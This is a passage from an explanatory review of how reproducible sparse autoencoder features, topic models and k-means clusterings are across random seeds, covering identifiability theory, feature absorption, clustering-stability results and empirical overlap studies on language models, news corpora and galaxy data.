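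Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace these conditions with ones that researchers can measure more easily. They also require two SAEs to activate the same features on the same input, in addition to having a stable dictionary. They prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct equally well while activating different features. For example, this can happen with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) when k = 2. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that real SAEs learn them.

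Their positive theorem requires features that are active on the same input, or on two randomly chosen inputs, to be nearly perpendicular. More precisely, for any code z that uses only the features active on either input,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the decoder and δ is small. The features must also occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. Two SAEs that meet these conditions and reconstruct almost every input well must then have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations. The difference shrinks to zero with the reconstruction error.

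Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to a TopK SAE. AbsTopK keeps the k largest activations by absolute value, so a feature can be negative. Their "identifiable SAE", or iSAE, adds a penalty that pushes features that are active together towards being perpendicular. A further variant, iSAE-ME, replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. They trained each type with several seeds on synthetic data, on the language model Pythia-160M and on the vision model DINOv2. The table shows some of the results, with inputs scaled to length 1. The last column is the Jaccard index between the sets of features that two matched SAEs activate on the same input.

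| Data | SAE | Squared error | Average decoder cosine | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The theory works well on the synthetic data, which are sparse sums of random directions. The standard TopK SAE fails badly there, but with a better encoder the error is nearly zero and the runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia, the SAE with the lowest error agrees least across seeds. The standard TopK SAEs have an average decoder cosine above 0.8, but their active features have an overlap of 0.398, which means that only about 23 of 40 are the same. So even when the dictionary is fairly stable, the runs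 disagree a lot about which features a given input contains.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle for iSAE-ME is mainly that optimisation gets stuck in local optima. They may be right, but an error of 0.148 is too large for the theorem to be very informative, and the activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Greater stability also made little difference in a practical test of how well the SAEs recovered specified concepts on Pythia, where all four types scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

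### A stable optimum can differ from the true features

Even without ties, the best dictionary may not contain the features that generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. If two features in an optimal dictionary have different directions, each must sometimes be active without the other. Hierarchical features such as "labrador" and "dog" break this rule, because "labrador" is active only when "dog" is.

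Let d be the direction for dogs and l a perpendicular direction for what is special about labradors, both of length 1. A labrador's activations are d + l. The features d and l + ½d reproduce the same point with strengths ½ and 1, and they also use two features. Because every combination that contains "labrador" also contains "dog", the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, and exact sparsity doesn't determine the second direction.

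The L1 penalty breaks this tie, but it favours a different set of features from the one that generated the data. With the features d and l, the penalty for a labrador is 1 + 1 = 2. With a single feature that points along d + l, it is only √2, or about 1.41. Given enough features, the optimal dictionary therefore has a labrador feature and a "dog" feature that stays off for labradors. Researchers call this effect feature absorption. Every run that finds the optimum would learn the same dictionary, although the data came from a general dog feature and a specific labrador feature.

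Dorrell checked one of the conditions on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active features, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it on the training dataset. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and on activations from other layers, where they became more common with distance from the training layer. This suggests that the SAE fits its own data well, but it doesn't show that another seed would find the same dictionary, because the conditions are necessary rather than sufficient, and different local optima can meet them.

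Dorrell shows that the problem has no bad local optima once the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 features for N data points, but that is an impractical number, about 500 billion features for a million points. An optimal dictionary of that size can give every data point its own feature, for the same reason that labradors get one. A single direction pointing at a data point gives a lower loss than two directions that add up to it. Points on the same ray from the SAE's offset can share a feature, so fewer features may be enough. Different runs could then agree on a dictionary that does little more than list the data points.

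### Concepts that fill a circle or a curve

All of this assumes that each concept has one direction, but some concepts don't seem to. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from Llama 3.1 8B for phrases that varied in one respect, such as day of the week, year, temperature or colour. The days formed a loop and the colours a curved surface. These shapes also affected the model's behaviour. Moving activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the probabilities of the next words smoothly.

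A concept that fills a circle around the origin has no single right set of directions. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle with non-negative activations, using at most two at a time. They can still do this after being rotated together by any angle. If the points are spread evenly, the L1 penalty is also unchanged. After a 60-degree rotation, each new direction is 60 degrees from its nearest old ones, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two SAEs could therefore represent the circle perfectly but share no features at a cosine threshold of 0.7. The same problem arises if the concept fills a flat region evenly in all directions.

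With more features, an SAE can also cover the shape piece by piece, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In the extreme case, shattering, separate features cover separate stretches and are almost never active together. In dilution, many overlapping features together represent the shape, and no small group accounts for all of it. The alternative is capture, where a small fixed group of features spans the subspace that contains the shape.

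To test when each occurs, the researchers built data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs on sparse mixtures of them. Capture was best at about four active features. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The researchers also trained five types of SAE on Llama and found mostly dilution. Adding features kept improving a shape's reconstruction even when the features well outnumbered its dimensions. In the representation of calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

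Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability across seeds, since different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid tilings. The argument is sound for an evenly filled circle, but it is less clear how much instability it explains in practice, because their main experiments examine how SAEs represent these shapes, not how the tilings differ between seeds. If they are right, groups of features should span similar subspaces in different runs even when the individual features don't match, a pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues explored in a simulation with low-rank data. The groups are hard to find, though. Decoder cosines failed to reveal which features belonged to the same shape, but patterns of joint activation worked better.

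### What stability reveals about the number of clusters

In clustering, many analysts use stability to choose the number of clusters k. They cluster several samples for each k and keep the value at which the results agree best. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the theory behind this practice. It defines instability as

Instab(k, n) = E[d(C, C′)]

where C and C′ are clusterings of two independent samples of n points. The distance d is the share of points that the two clusterings label differently, after relabelling the clusters of one to fit the other as well as possible.

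Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied an idealised clustering algorithm that always finds the global optimum. They proved that instability falls to zero as the sample size grows if the objective has a unique optimum for the full distribution, and stays above zero if it has several. This holds whether or not the number of clusters is correct.

If three tight groups of equal weight lie at 0, 2 and 10 on a line, the best division into two clusters joins the groups at 0 and 2. It beats the alternatives by a wide margin, so large samples always give the same wrong answer. If the groups lie at 0, 5 and 10 instead, the middle group can join either neighbour equally well. Random variation in the sample decides which, so two samples give different clusterings about half the time, and those clusterings differ on a third of the points. Instability therefore settles near one sixth. Two is the wrong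 number of clusters in both cases, but only the second is unstable, because its groups are symmetric.

Real distributions are rarely perfectly symmetric, so with enough data an ideal algorithm should be stable for nearly every k. Stability therefore seems useless for choosing k. Von Luxburg calls this interpretation "distressing", but two later results qualify it.

Shamir and Tishby studied how fast instability disappears and showed that instability multiplied by √n approaches a limit that usually depends on k. For example, if instability were 0.5/√n for three clusters and 2/√n for four, both would vanish as n grows, but the second would always be four times the first. The limit depends largely on how many points lie near the boundaries between clusters, because when a boundary shifts slightly from one sample to the next, more points change sides if it runs through a dense region. If k is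 too large, a boundary has to cut through a real cluster, which tends to make the result less stable. But the result may look perfectly stable when k is too small, because the boundaries can all lie in the gaps between clusters.

A clustering can still be stable when its boundary lies in a dense region, if the centres vary only parallel to the boundary. Von Luxburg considers such cases artificial and expects the general pattern to hold in practice.

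The other qualification is that the actual k-means algorithm can get stuck in local optima. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg analysed two well-separated bell-shaped clusters on a line, with a starting procedure that places at least one centre in each. The algorithm reliably finds both clusters when k = 2, but when k = 3 it splits one of them, and each is about equally likely to be split. The local optima are useful here because they reveal that k is too large. Von Luxburg distinguishes this jumping between solutions from the jittering of one solution's boundaries across samples, and suspects that jumping accounts for more of the instability that analysts observe.

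If k is too small, the actual algorithm can be stable or unstable. In one of von Luxburg's examples, k-means with k = 2 nearly always merged the same two of three clusters that held equal shares of the points. When one cluster held 60 per cent of the points and the others 20 per cent each, the merged pair varied from run to run.

Stability is therefore best supported as a warning against too many clusters, and only under fairly narrow conditions. The clusters must be compact and well separated, since k-means cannot represent long or twisted ones with a single centre each. There should also be closer to 10 of them than 100. With many clusters, the starting procedure is more likely to miss some, and one badly placed boundary hardly affects the total. These results give little guidance on whether a topic model should have 100 topics or 105, and even less on how wide an SAE should be.

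## Topic models and k-means run again from new random starts

How much topics change between runs depends heavily on the text collection. Belford and colleagues ran LDA and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) 100 times each on ten collections, changing only the seed. People had already sorted the documents into categories, and each model was set to produce as many topics as the collection had categories.

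The table shows six of the collections. The word score is the average Jaccard index between matched lists of ten top words. The document score is the normalized mutual information between two runs. It measures how well a document's strongest topic in one run predicts its strongest topic in the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Collection | Documents | Topics | Words, LDA | Words, NMF | Documents, LDA | Documents, NMF |
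|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 2,225 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| *Irish Times* | 3,246 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| *New York Times*, 2003 | 11,527 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia, narrow subjects | 4,986 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Newsgroup posts | 18,662 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Tweets, by user and week | 40,498 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

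A word score of 0.53 means that about seven of ten words are shared, and 0.86 means about nine. Seven topics from the *Irish Times* were less stable than twenty from the tweets, so more topics do not always mean less stability. NMF had a higher word score than LDA on eight of the ten collections, but the algorithm may not be the only reason, because NMF used weighted word frequencies and LDA used raw counts.

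Agreement varied widely between pairs of runs, which the averages don't show. For NMF on the BBC articles, the word score had a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.21. No pair can score above 1, so some must have scored far below the mean. The figures would be roughly the same if three quarters of the pairs were identical and the rest scored about 0.5. This spread looks more like the jumping between solutions that von Luxburg described than like small shifts in one solution.

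In all 4,950 pairs of LDA runs on the *New York Times* articles, the two runs assigned at least one document to different topics. The sport topic had "football", "giants" and "jets" among its top words in one run, and "yankees", "mets" and "nets" in another. The first list suggests American football, and the second suggests baseball and basketball.

The most typical documents changed more. Even the two sport topics that share nine of their ten top words share only two of their ten top documents. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because hundreds of articles may be almost entirely about sport, so tiny differences decide which ten come first. But researchers often read the top documents to work out what a topic means, and they would read mostly different articles after each run.

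In more extreme cases, whole topics appear in one run and disappear in the next. The number of topics is fixed, so a run that gives baseball its own topic has to merge or drop something else. Belford and colleagues warn that an expert's interpretation of the collection may then change considerably. They also warn against "redundant stability", in which an arbitrary but fixed starting point makes every run identical without improving the topics.

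### Stable and unstable topics in the same model

A single score for the whole model can also hide large differences between topics. Mantyla and colleagues pooled the 400 topics from their 20 LDA runs on Firefox programmers' notes and clustered them into 20 groups. They scored each group by rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked word lists and gives more weight to the top words. Identical lists score 1, lists with no words in common score 0, and the same ten words in reverse order score about 0.5.

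The most stable group, which was about reversing earlier changes, scored 0.948. All 20 of its topics began with "backed", "changeset", "tree", "closed" and "backout", in that order. The least stable group scored 0.335. One of its topics began with "update", "add" and "version", and another with "style", "animation" and "element". It is hard to say what this group is about, because programmers use words like "update" and "add" in all kinds of notes.

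The low score may partly come from the grouping method, which does not require each group to contain one topic from each run. The group with the eleventh-highest score had more than 20 topics, so at least one run supplied more than one of them, while the least stable group had only 18. Some of the topics in the least stable group may be leftovers that fitted nowhere else, rather than versions of one unstable topic. Even so, a user who saw only one run would get stable and unstable topics in the same format, with nothing to show that some are far more repeatable than others.

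### How a finding can depend on the run

A topic model can get stuck at a local optimum, also called a local mode. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016) examine this problem in *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*. It matters to social scientists because they usually go beyond the word lists to compare how much different groups write about a topic, and that comparison can depend on which mode the model reaches.

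Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two newspapers writes more about the economy. Out of 100 articles each, the first paper has 20 on unemployment and 5 on trade, and the second has 10 on unemployment and 25 on trade. Both also cover foreign policy, and the model has too few topics for trade to have its own. In one mode, the model groups the trade articles with those on unemployment. The researcher calls this topic "economy", and it makes up 25 per cent of the first paper and 35 per cent of the second. In another mode, the model groups the trade articles with those on foreign policy. The "economy" topic then makes up 20 per cent of the first paper and 10 per cent of the second, so the first paper now appears to write more about the economy.

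Both groupings are plausible, and the top words could easily justify the same label in both. A standard error from a single run would not reflect the difference between runs, because it is calculated as if that run's topics were fixed.

### Neural topic models

Newer topic models use neural networks to infer the topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, compared four of them with LDA as implemented in Mallet, a software package that fits LDA by sampling. One of the four, the contextualized topic model (CTM), also receives an embedding of each document, a list of numbers that a pretrained language model produces to represent the text. Unlike some later methods, none of the four uses a language model to write the topics.

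The researchers used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress, with two vocabulary sizes and 25 to 200 topics. They ran each model ten times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, because users have no reliable way to find the best ones. They then repeated the experiment with fixed settings, changing only the seed. The table shows the average distance between matched topics, based on rank-biased overlap, for 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words. Lower values mean greater stability.

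| Model | Bills, settings vary | Bills, only seed varies | Wikipedia, settings vary | Wikipedia, only seed varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (Mallet) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Scholar | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Scholar+KD | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| D-VAE | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| CTM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

When the settings vary, LDA is far more stable than any of the neural models. Fixing the settings narrows the gap, and on Wikipedia D-VAE becomes almost as stable as LDA. Much of the instability of three of the neural models therefore came from their settings rather than the seed. Fixing the settings hardly helped CTM, which suggests that pretrained embeddings do not remove the effect of the seed. The embeddings are the same in every run, but the network that turns them into topics still starts from random weights.

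The ranking of documents within topics was less stable than the ranking of words, as in the sport example. In the Wikipedia test where only the seed varied, the distance between document rankings was 0.62 for LDA and 0.69 to 0.90 for the neural models.

With 200 topics on the bills and only the seed varying, Scholar+KD was more stable than LDA. Its distance between runs was 0.29, compared with 0.37 for LDA and 0.62 for CTM. But its topics matched the categories that people had given the bills least well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.13, compared with 0.22 for LDA and 0.18 for CTM.

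### Different topics, similar arrangements of documents

Two runs can return different word lists and still agree on which documents are alike. In *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) therefore compared how LDA arranged the documents, not the topics it found. They used 24,378 album reviews from the music magazine *Pitchfork* and trained ten models with different seeds for each of nine topic counts, from 5 to 1,000.

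For each model, they made a table of how much the topic mixtures differed between each pair of reviews in a subset of 1,000. They then compared the models' tables by Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after shifting, rescaling and rotating one table to fit the other as closely as possible. As a null control, they also compared these tables with tables of random numbers.

| Topics | Average distance between seeds | Standard deviation | Average distance from random tables |
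|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.096 | 0.996 |
| 15 | 0.271 | 0.037 | 0.994 |
| 50 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.991 |
| 200 | 0.249 | 0.016 | 0.982 |
| 500 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.016 | 0.923 |

The seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200. But the difference between 5 and 500 topics is small, and the distances at 5 topics vary widely, so I would not put much weight on 5 being the worst. With only 5 topics, each probably has to combine several subjects, and a different combination changes the distances between many reviews at once.

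At every number of topics, models from two different seeds were much closer to each other than to random tables. Changing the seed made almost as much difference as doubling the number of topics. Models with 100 and 200 topics were 0.27 apart on average, compared with 0.26 for two models with 100 topics. These results come from one collection, but they suggest that the overall arrangement of documents can be fairly stable even when the order of the top documents is not.

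### 200 starts for 7,338 galaxies

Astronomers have a similar problem when they use k-means to sort galaxies into types. In *Reproducible k-means clustering in galaxy feature data from the GAMA survey*, Turner, Kelvin and colleagues (2018) clustered 7,338 nearby galaxies from the Galaxy And Mass Assembly survey. They described each galaxy by its stellar mass, colour, radius, star formation rate relative to mass, and Sérsic index, which measures how concentrated its light is. They put the five features on a common scale so that none would dominate the distances that k-means calculates.

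For every k from 2 to 15, they ran k-means 200 times with k-means++ starting points. They compared clusterings by Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(k − 1)))

N is the number of galaxies. χ² measures how far the numbers of galaxies shared by each pair of clusters, one from each run, are from those expected for unrelated clusterings. V is 0 for unrelated clusterings and 1 for identical ones. A run's stability score was its median V with the other runs at the same k.

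The scores fell into two groups with a gap at about 0.9. At k = 2, 3, 5 and 6, all runs scored above 0.9 except one at k = 3. Even at k = 6, no two runs differed by more than about 100 galaxies. At k = 4, only 123 of the 200 runs scored above 0.9, and at k = 7 only 113. From k = 8 onwards, runs typically differed by thousands of galaxies.

Galaxies fall broadly into a red group, with little star formation, and a blue group that is still forming stars. At k = 3, k-means split the blue group in two. At k = 4, it could either split the red group or split the blue group further, and which split it made depended on the random start. At k = 5, it could make both splits, so the runs agreed again.

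Turner and colleagues then tested whether the results held up in new samples. They made 7,338 bootstrap samples by drawing galaxies from the data with replacement until each sample was as large as the original, so some galaxies appeared several times in a sample and more than a third were usually missing. They ran k-means once on each sample and used the resulting centres to classify the original galaxies.

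Stability fell at every k. The solutions at k = 2, 3, 5 and 6 remained the most stable, but k = 6 lost more stability than the other three, and k = 7 no longer had a stable group of runs. The bootstrap also showed which clusters were poorly determined. At k = 2, the average mass of the blue galaxies was uncertain by about 1 per cent. At k = 6, the lower limit for one blue cluster was about half the estimate.

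Turner and colleagues conclude that the local galaxy population naturally splits into 2, 3, 5 and at most 6 groups. The evidence is strong that k-means can repeat these divisions, but weaker that they are natural. The two clusters at k = 2 were almost perfectly repeatable, yet the red one extended well into the region that astronomers usually assign to blue galaxies. The data form an elongated cloud, with 59 per cent of the variance along one direction. K-means tends to cut such a cloud near the middle, and would probably do so just as reliably if there were no gap between red and blue galaxies.

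### What a single run leaves out

An astronomer who ran k-means once with k = 4 would have reported either two kinds of red galaxy or an extra kind of blue one, without knowing that another start could give the other result. If they kept only the best of many starts, they would have one division to publish but would not learn that the other was almost as common. Checking would have taken little time, since all 200 runs at one value of k took about three minutes on a laptop. Mantyla and colleagues needed less than two minutes for each LDA model.

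When a topic model gives different results on each run, social scientists lose the reproducibility they would normally demand of human coders. In content analysis, people read texts and assign them to categories, and Chuang, Roberts and colleagues note in *TopicCheck* that discussion of this method centres heavily on reproducibility. Rerunning a topic model is equivalent to asking a coder to sort the same texts again a month later. But Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 35 papers that proposed new neural topic models and found none that compared models on stability.

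Unstable topics can still be useful. Someone who wants an overview of 20,000 articles, or a way to find the ones about sport, can use any run that groups similar articles together. The comparison of CTM and Scholar+KD on the bills supports this, since the less repeatable model matched human categories better. Stine and Deitrick suggest that the differences between runs can also be informative, because each run offers another view of the same texts.

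The defence is weaker for the way researchers mostly use topic models. Hoyle and colleagues also examined 50 randomly chosen studies from outside computer science that cited the original LDA paper. In 94 per cent, the researchers used the model to discover categories, and in 64 per cent they used its topic mixtures to categorise or represent individual texts. Researchers who then compare the two newspapers' coverage of the economy need the trade articles to end up in the same topic on every run, or at least a warning that they do not.

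## Sparse autoencoders trained again from new seeds

Paulo and Belrose ran the same kind of test on TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one part of the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features under the strict rule described earlier, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree.

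The January 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR in 2026 give the same figure. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both researchers work, gave 53 per cent for what seems to be the same setup. The reason for the drop is unclear, but its size suggests that a ten-point gap between two studies may not mean much. The post also explains the threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.7 excludes over 99 per cent of the features for which the two matchings disagree.

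Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. The share of features that appear in only one SAE fell only from 58 per cent with two SAEs to about 35 per cent with nine. If every feature had the same 58 per cent chance of lacking a counterpart in each new run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight other SAEs. Some features must therefore be much less likely to recur than others. They also found that a curve that levels off above zero fits the decline better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some features would never have a counterpart, though nine SAEs are not many for such an extrapolation.

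On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. This is the lowest of the paper's headline figures and the one other papers usually quote. Llama is much larger than Pythia, and its SAEs had four times as many features and were trained on different text, so the comparison does not show which of these differences lowered the overlap.

### Width, sparsity and training time

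The experiments on Pythia separate these factors better. When Paulo and Belrose changed only the number of features, wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same pattern. In its experiments, 92 per cent of features had a match at a width of 512, 87 per cent at 4,096 and 55 per cent at 32,768, although the widest SAEs also had twice as many active features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with only 15 features that was retrained five times. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93 per cent) had a match.

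Overlap also fell as more features were active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k, the number of features active per input. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64 per cent of features were stable at k = 64 and 56 per cent at k = 128, but only 3 per cent at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 were dead, which explains part of the drop, but only about 16 per cent of the live ones were stable.

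Longer training makes features more stable across seeds. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could label as clearly stable or unstable, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when the features have settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained on a small modular arithmetic network stopped improving at reconstruction after 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random directions. Stopping training when the loss flattens may therefore give a much lower measure of stability than the same SAE would eventually reach.

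The EleutherAI post suggested that feature absorption, the effect behind the earlier example of dogs and labradors, might affect different concepts in different seeds. In the paper, Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because it tends to increase with longer training and with fewer active features, both of which increase agreement between seeds.

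### Frequency and crowding

The features that were active most often usually had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest usually had none. Between these extremes, many features without a counterpart were active more often than some that had counterparts in all eight, so frequency alone could not reliably separate the two groups.

Lim and colleagues measured how well a feature's frequency predicts whether it is stable, using the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Frequency reached only 0.61. A feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which measures how crowded its surroundings are, reached 0.82. A combination of six measurements from a single run reached 0.87.

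Features in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose slightly different directions. A feature in a crowded region could also pass the threshold by matching an unrelated neighbour, so they compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched features, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matches therefore seem to be the same features, at least in the sense that they respond to the same text.

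### Good explanations for features that don't recur

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the features missing from other runs are just noise. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write an explanation of each feature from 40 examples of text that activated it. The model then had to use the explanation to tell 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The detection score is the share it got right, and guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

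Features that recurred in more SAEs had higher scores on average, but a sizeable fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.97 both responded to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes".

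The unmatched examples are not typical, because Paulo and Belrose chose pairs in which one feature had a very good explanation and the other a poor one. They still show that a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful. The second SAE may still have the information about country names, spread over several other features.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activations, not a universal list of its features. They also observe that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger, which makes it less likely that a wide enough SAE would find such a list.

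### The argument for making consistency a standard criterion

Song and colleagues accept that many SAEs are inconsistent but think researchers can make them much more consistent. They want papers on SAE methods to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction error and sparsity.

They argue that agreement between runs might show when k, the number of features a TopK SAE may use for each input, is too large. Reconstruction error cannot show this, because reconstruction always improves as k increases. They also argue that instability wastes work. If a team labels thousands of features and the next training run returns different ones, much of the labelling has to start again. Researchers also steer a model's behaviour by strengthening or removing individual features, which makes more sense if those features recur across runs.

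The 2025 version of the paper called consistency an essential criterion. The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 is more measured, recommending that researchers report consistency whenever they develop or compare SAE methods or release an SAE. For a one-off study of a particular model, it says the computing time may be better used elsewhere, as long as the researchers list the missing test as a limitation. In Song and colleagues' experience, two or three runs are enough for a steady average.

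They also answer the objection that such a requirement would discourage exploration. They say that exploring with a single SAE is fine, but that claims about causes or safety need features whose stability someone has measured. This seems reasonable and is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's results. The two groups disagree mainly about how much stability is achievable and with which type of SAE.

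### Synthetic data: 0.97 against 0.63

Song and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and made each of 50,000 data points by adding three of them with random strengths. They trained TopK SAEs and standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, and scored each dictionary against the true one with the mean correlation coefficient introduced earlier. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and standard SAEs 0.63. Agreement between runs rose and fell with this score, so they propose measuring agreement instead when the true features are unknown.

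In only eight dimensions, 16 random directions match another 16 by chance with an average score of roughly 0.6. The low score therefore means that the standard SAEs recovered little or nothing of the true dictionary.

But the test favours TopK in at least two ways. Every data point contained exactly three directions, and the TopK SAEs were set to use three features. In a similar test with eight true directions per data point, recovery was best when k was also eight, and fell sharply for smaller values of k and more slowly for larger ones. The other advantage, which may be accidental, is that the strengths came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU feature cannot have a negative activation, so a standard SAE would need two features for each direction and had only one. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proof keeps negative values. If they used the same encoder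 in this experiment, some of the gap is unrelated to sparsity.

Two further tests on artificial data show that agreement between runs can differ from recovery of the true directions. When SAEs had twice as many features as the data had directions, they scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 between runs, because of the selection ambiguity described earlier. When they had a tenth as many features as directions, which is probably closer to the situation in real language models, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. Under such a shortage, SAEs also gave a disproportionate share of their features to common concepts. In one test, a group of directions that occurred twice as often received about two and a half times as many features, which helps explain why rare features are less stable.

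### About 0.80 on language models

For the tests on real activations, Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE with several seeds, using 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. They tried several sparsity settings for each type and reported the one with the highest agreement between runs. The table shows five of the types. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch rather than the number for each token. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. JumpReLU learns a minimum activation for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.

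| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

TopK ranked first and the standard SAE last on both models. JumpReLU improved so much from Pythia to Gemma that a ranking from one model may not hold for others.

The ratings of feature explanations described earlier, which rose steeply with the cosine, came from two of these TopK SAEs on Pythia. About 83 per cent of the matched pairs fell into the highest of five similarity groups, with cosines above 0.58. In one pair from that group, both features responded to the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags, and GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of their explanations 10 out of 10. In a pair from the lowest group, one feature responded to mathematical markup and the other to the start of code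 blocks, and the rating was 2.

In one exception, two features for the word "yellow" received a rating of 9 although they were in the second-highest group, where cosines are below 0.58. Under a threshold of 0.7, they would count as different features.

### Why 0.80 and 30 per cent do not contradict each other

The 30 per cent figure comes from SAEs with a much wider dictionary, trained on a much larger model. But even a single pair of SAEs could produce both figures, because one is an average cosine and the other is a share of features.

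Paulo and Belrose's rule can count only 30 per cent of features as shared when the average decoder cosine is 0.80, because it also has an encoder condition. If only 30 per cent of features had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, the average would be below 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, even if those features matched perfectly. But suppose 30 per cent of features have a cosine of 0.95 in both the encoder and the decoder, and the other 70 per cent have 0.74 in the decoder and 0.5 in the encoder. The average decoder cosine is then 0.80, but the rule counts only the first 30 per cent as shared.

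Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured the same SAEs in all three ways. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with a penalty on large weights. Among the features that survived training, the average cosine was about 0.7, about half had a decoder cosine above 0.7, and about 35 per cent were shared under the strict rule. They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, where the gaps can be far larger:

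| SAEs on digit images | Average cosine | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | Shared under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoder, no weight penalty | 0.48 | 48% | 1.7% |
| Unconstrained decoder, weight penalty | 0.51 | 7% | 4.9% |

The SAEs in the second row have the higher average but a far smaller share of features above the threshold, so the two measures can rank SAEs in opposite orders.

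The different scores explain only part of the gap between the two papers. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs were probably also somewhat less stable than the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for features on which their two matchings agree and 0.33 for the rest, so their overall average must lie between these values, and probably between 0.5 and 0.7. The two papers' scores are not exactly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose's similarity seems to include the encoder.

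### Is TopK more or less stable than ReLU?

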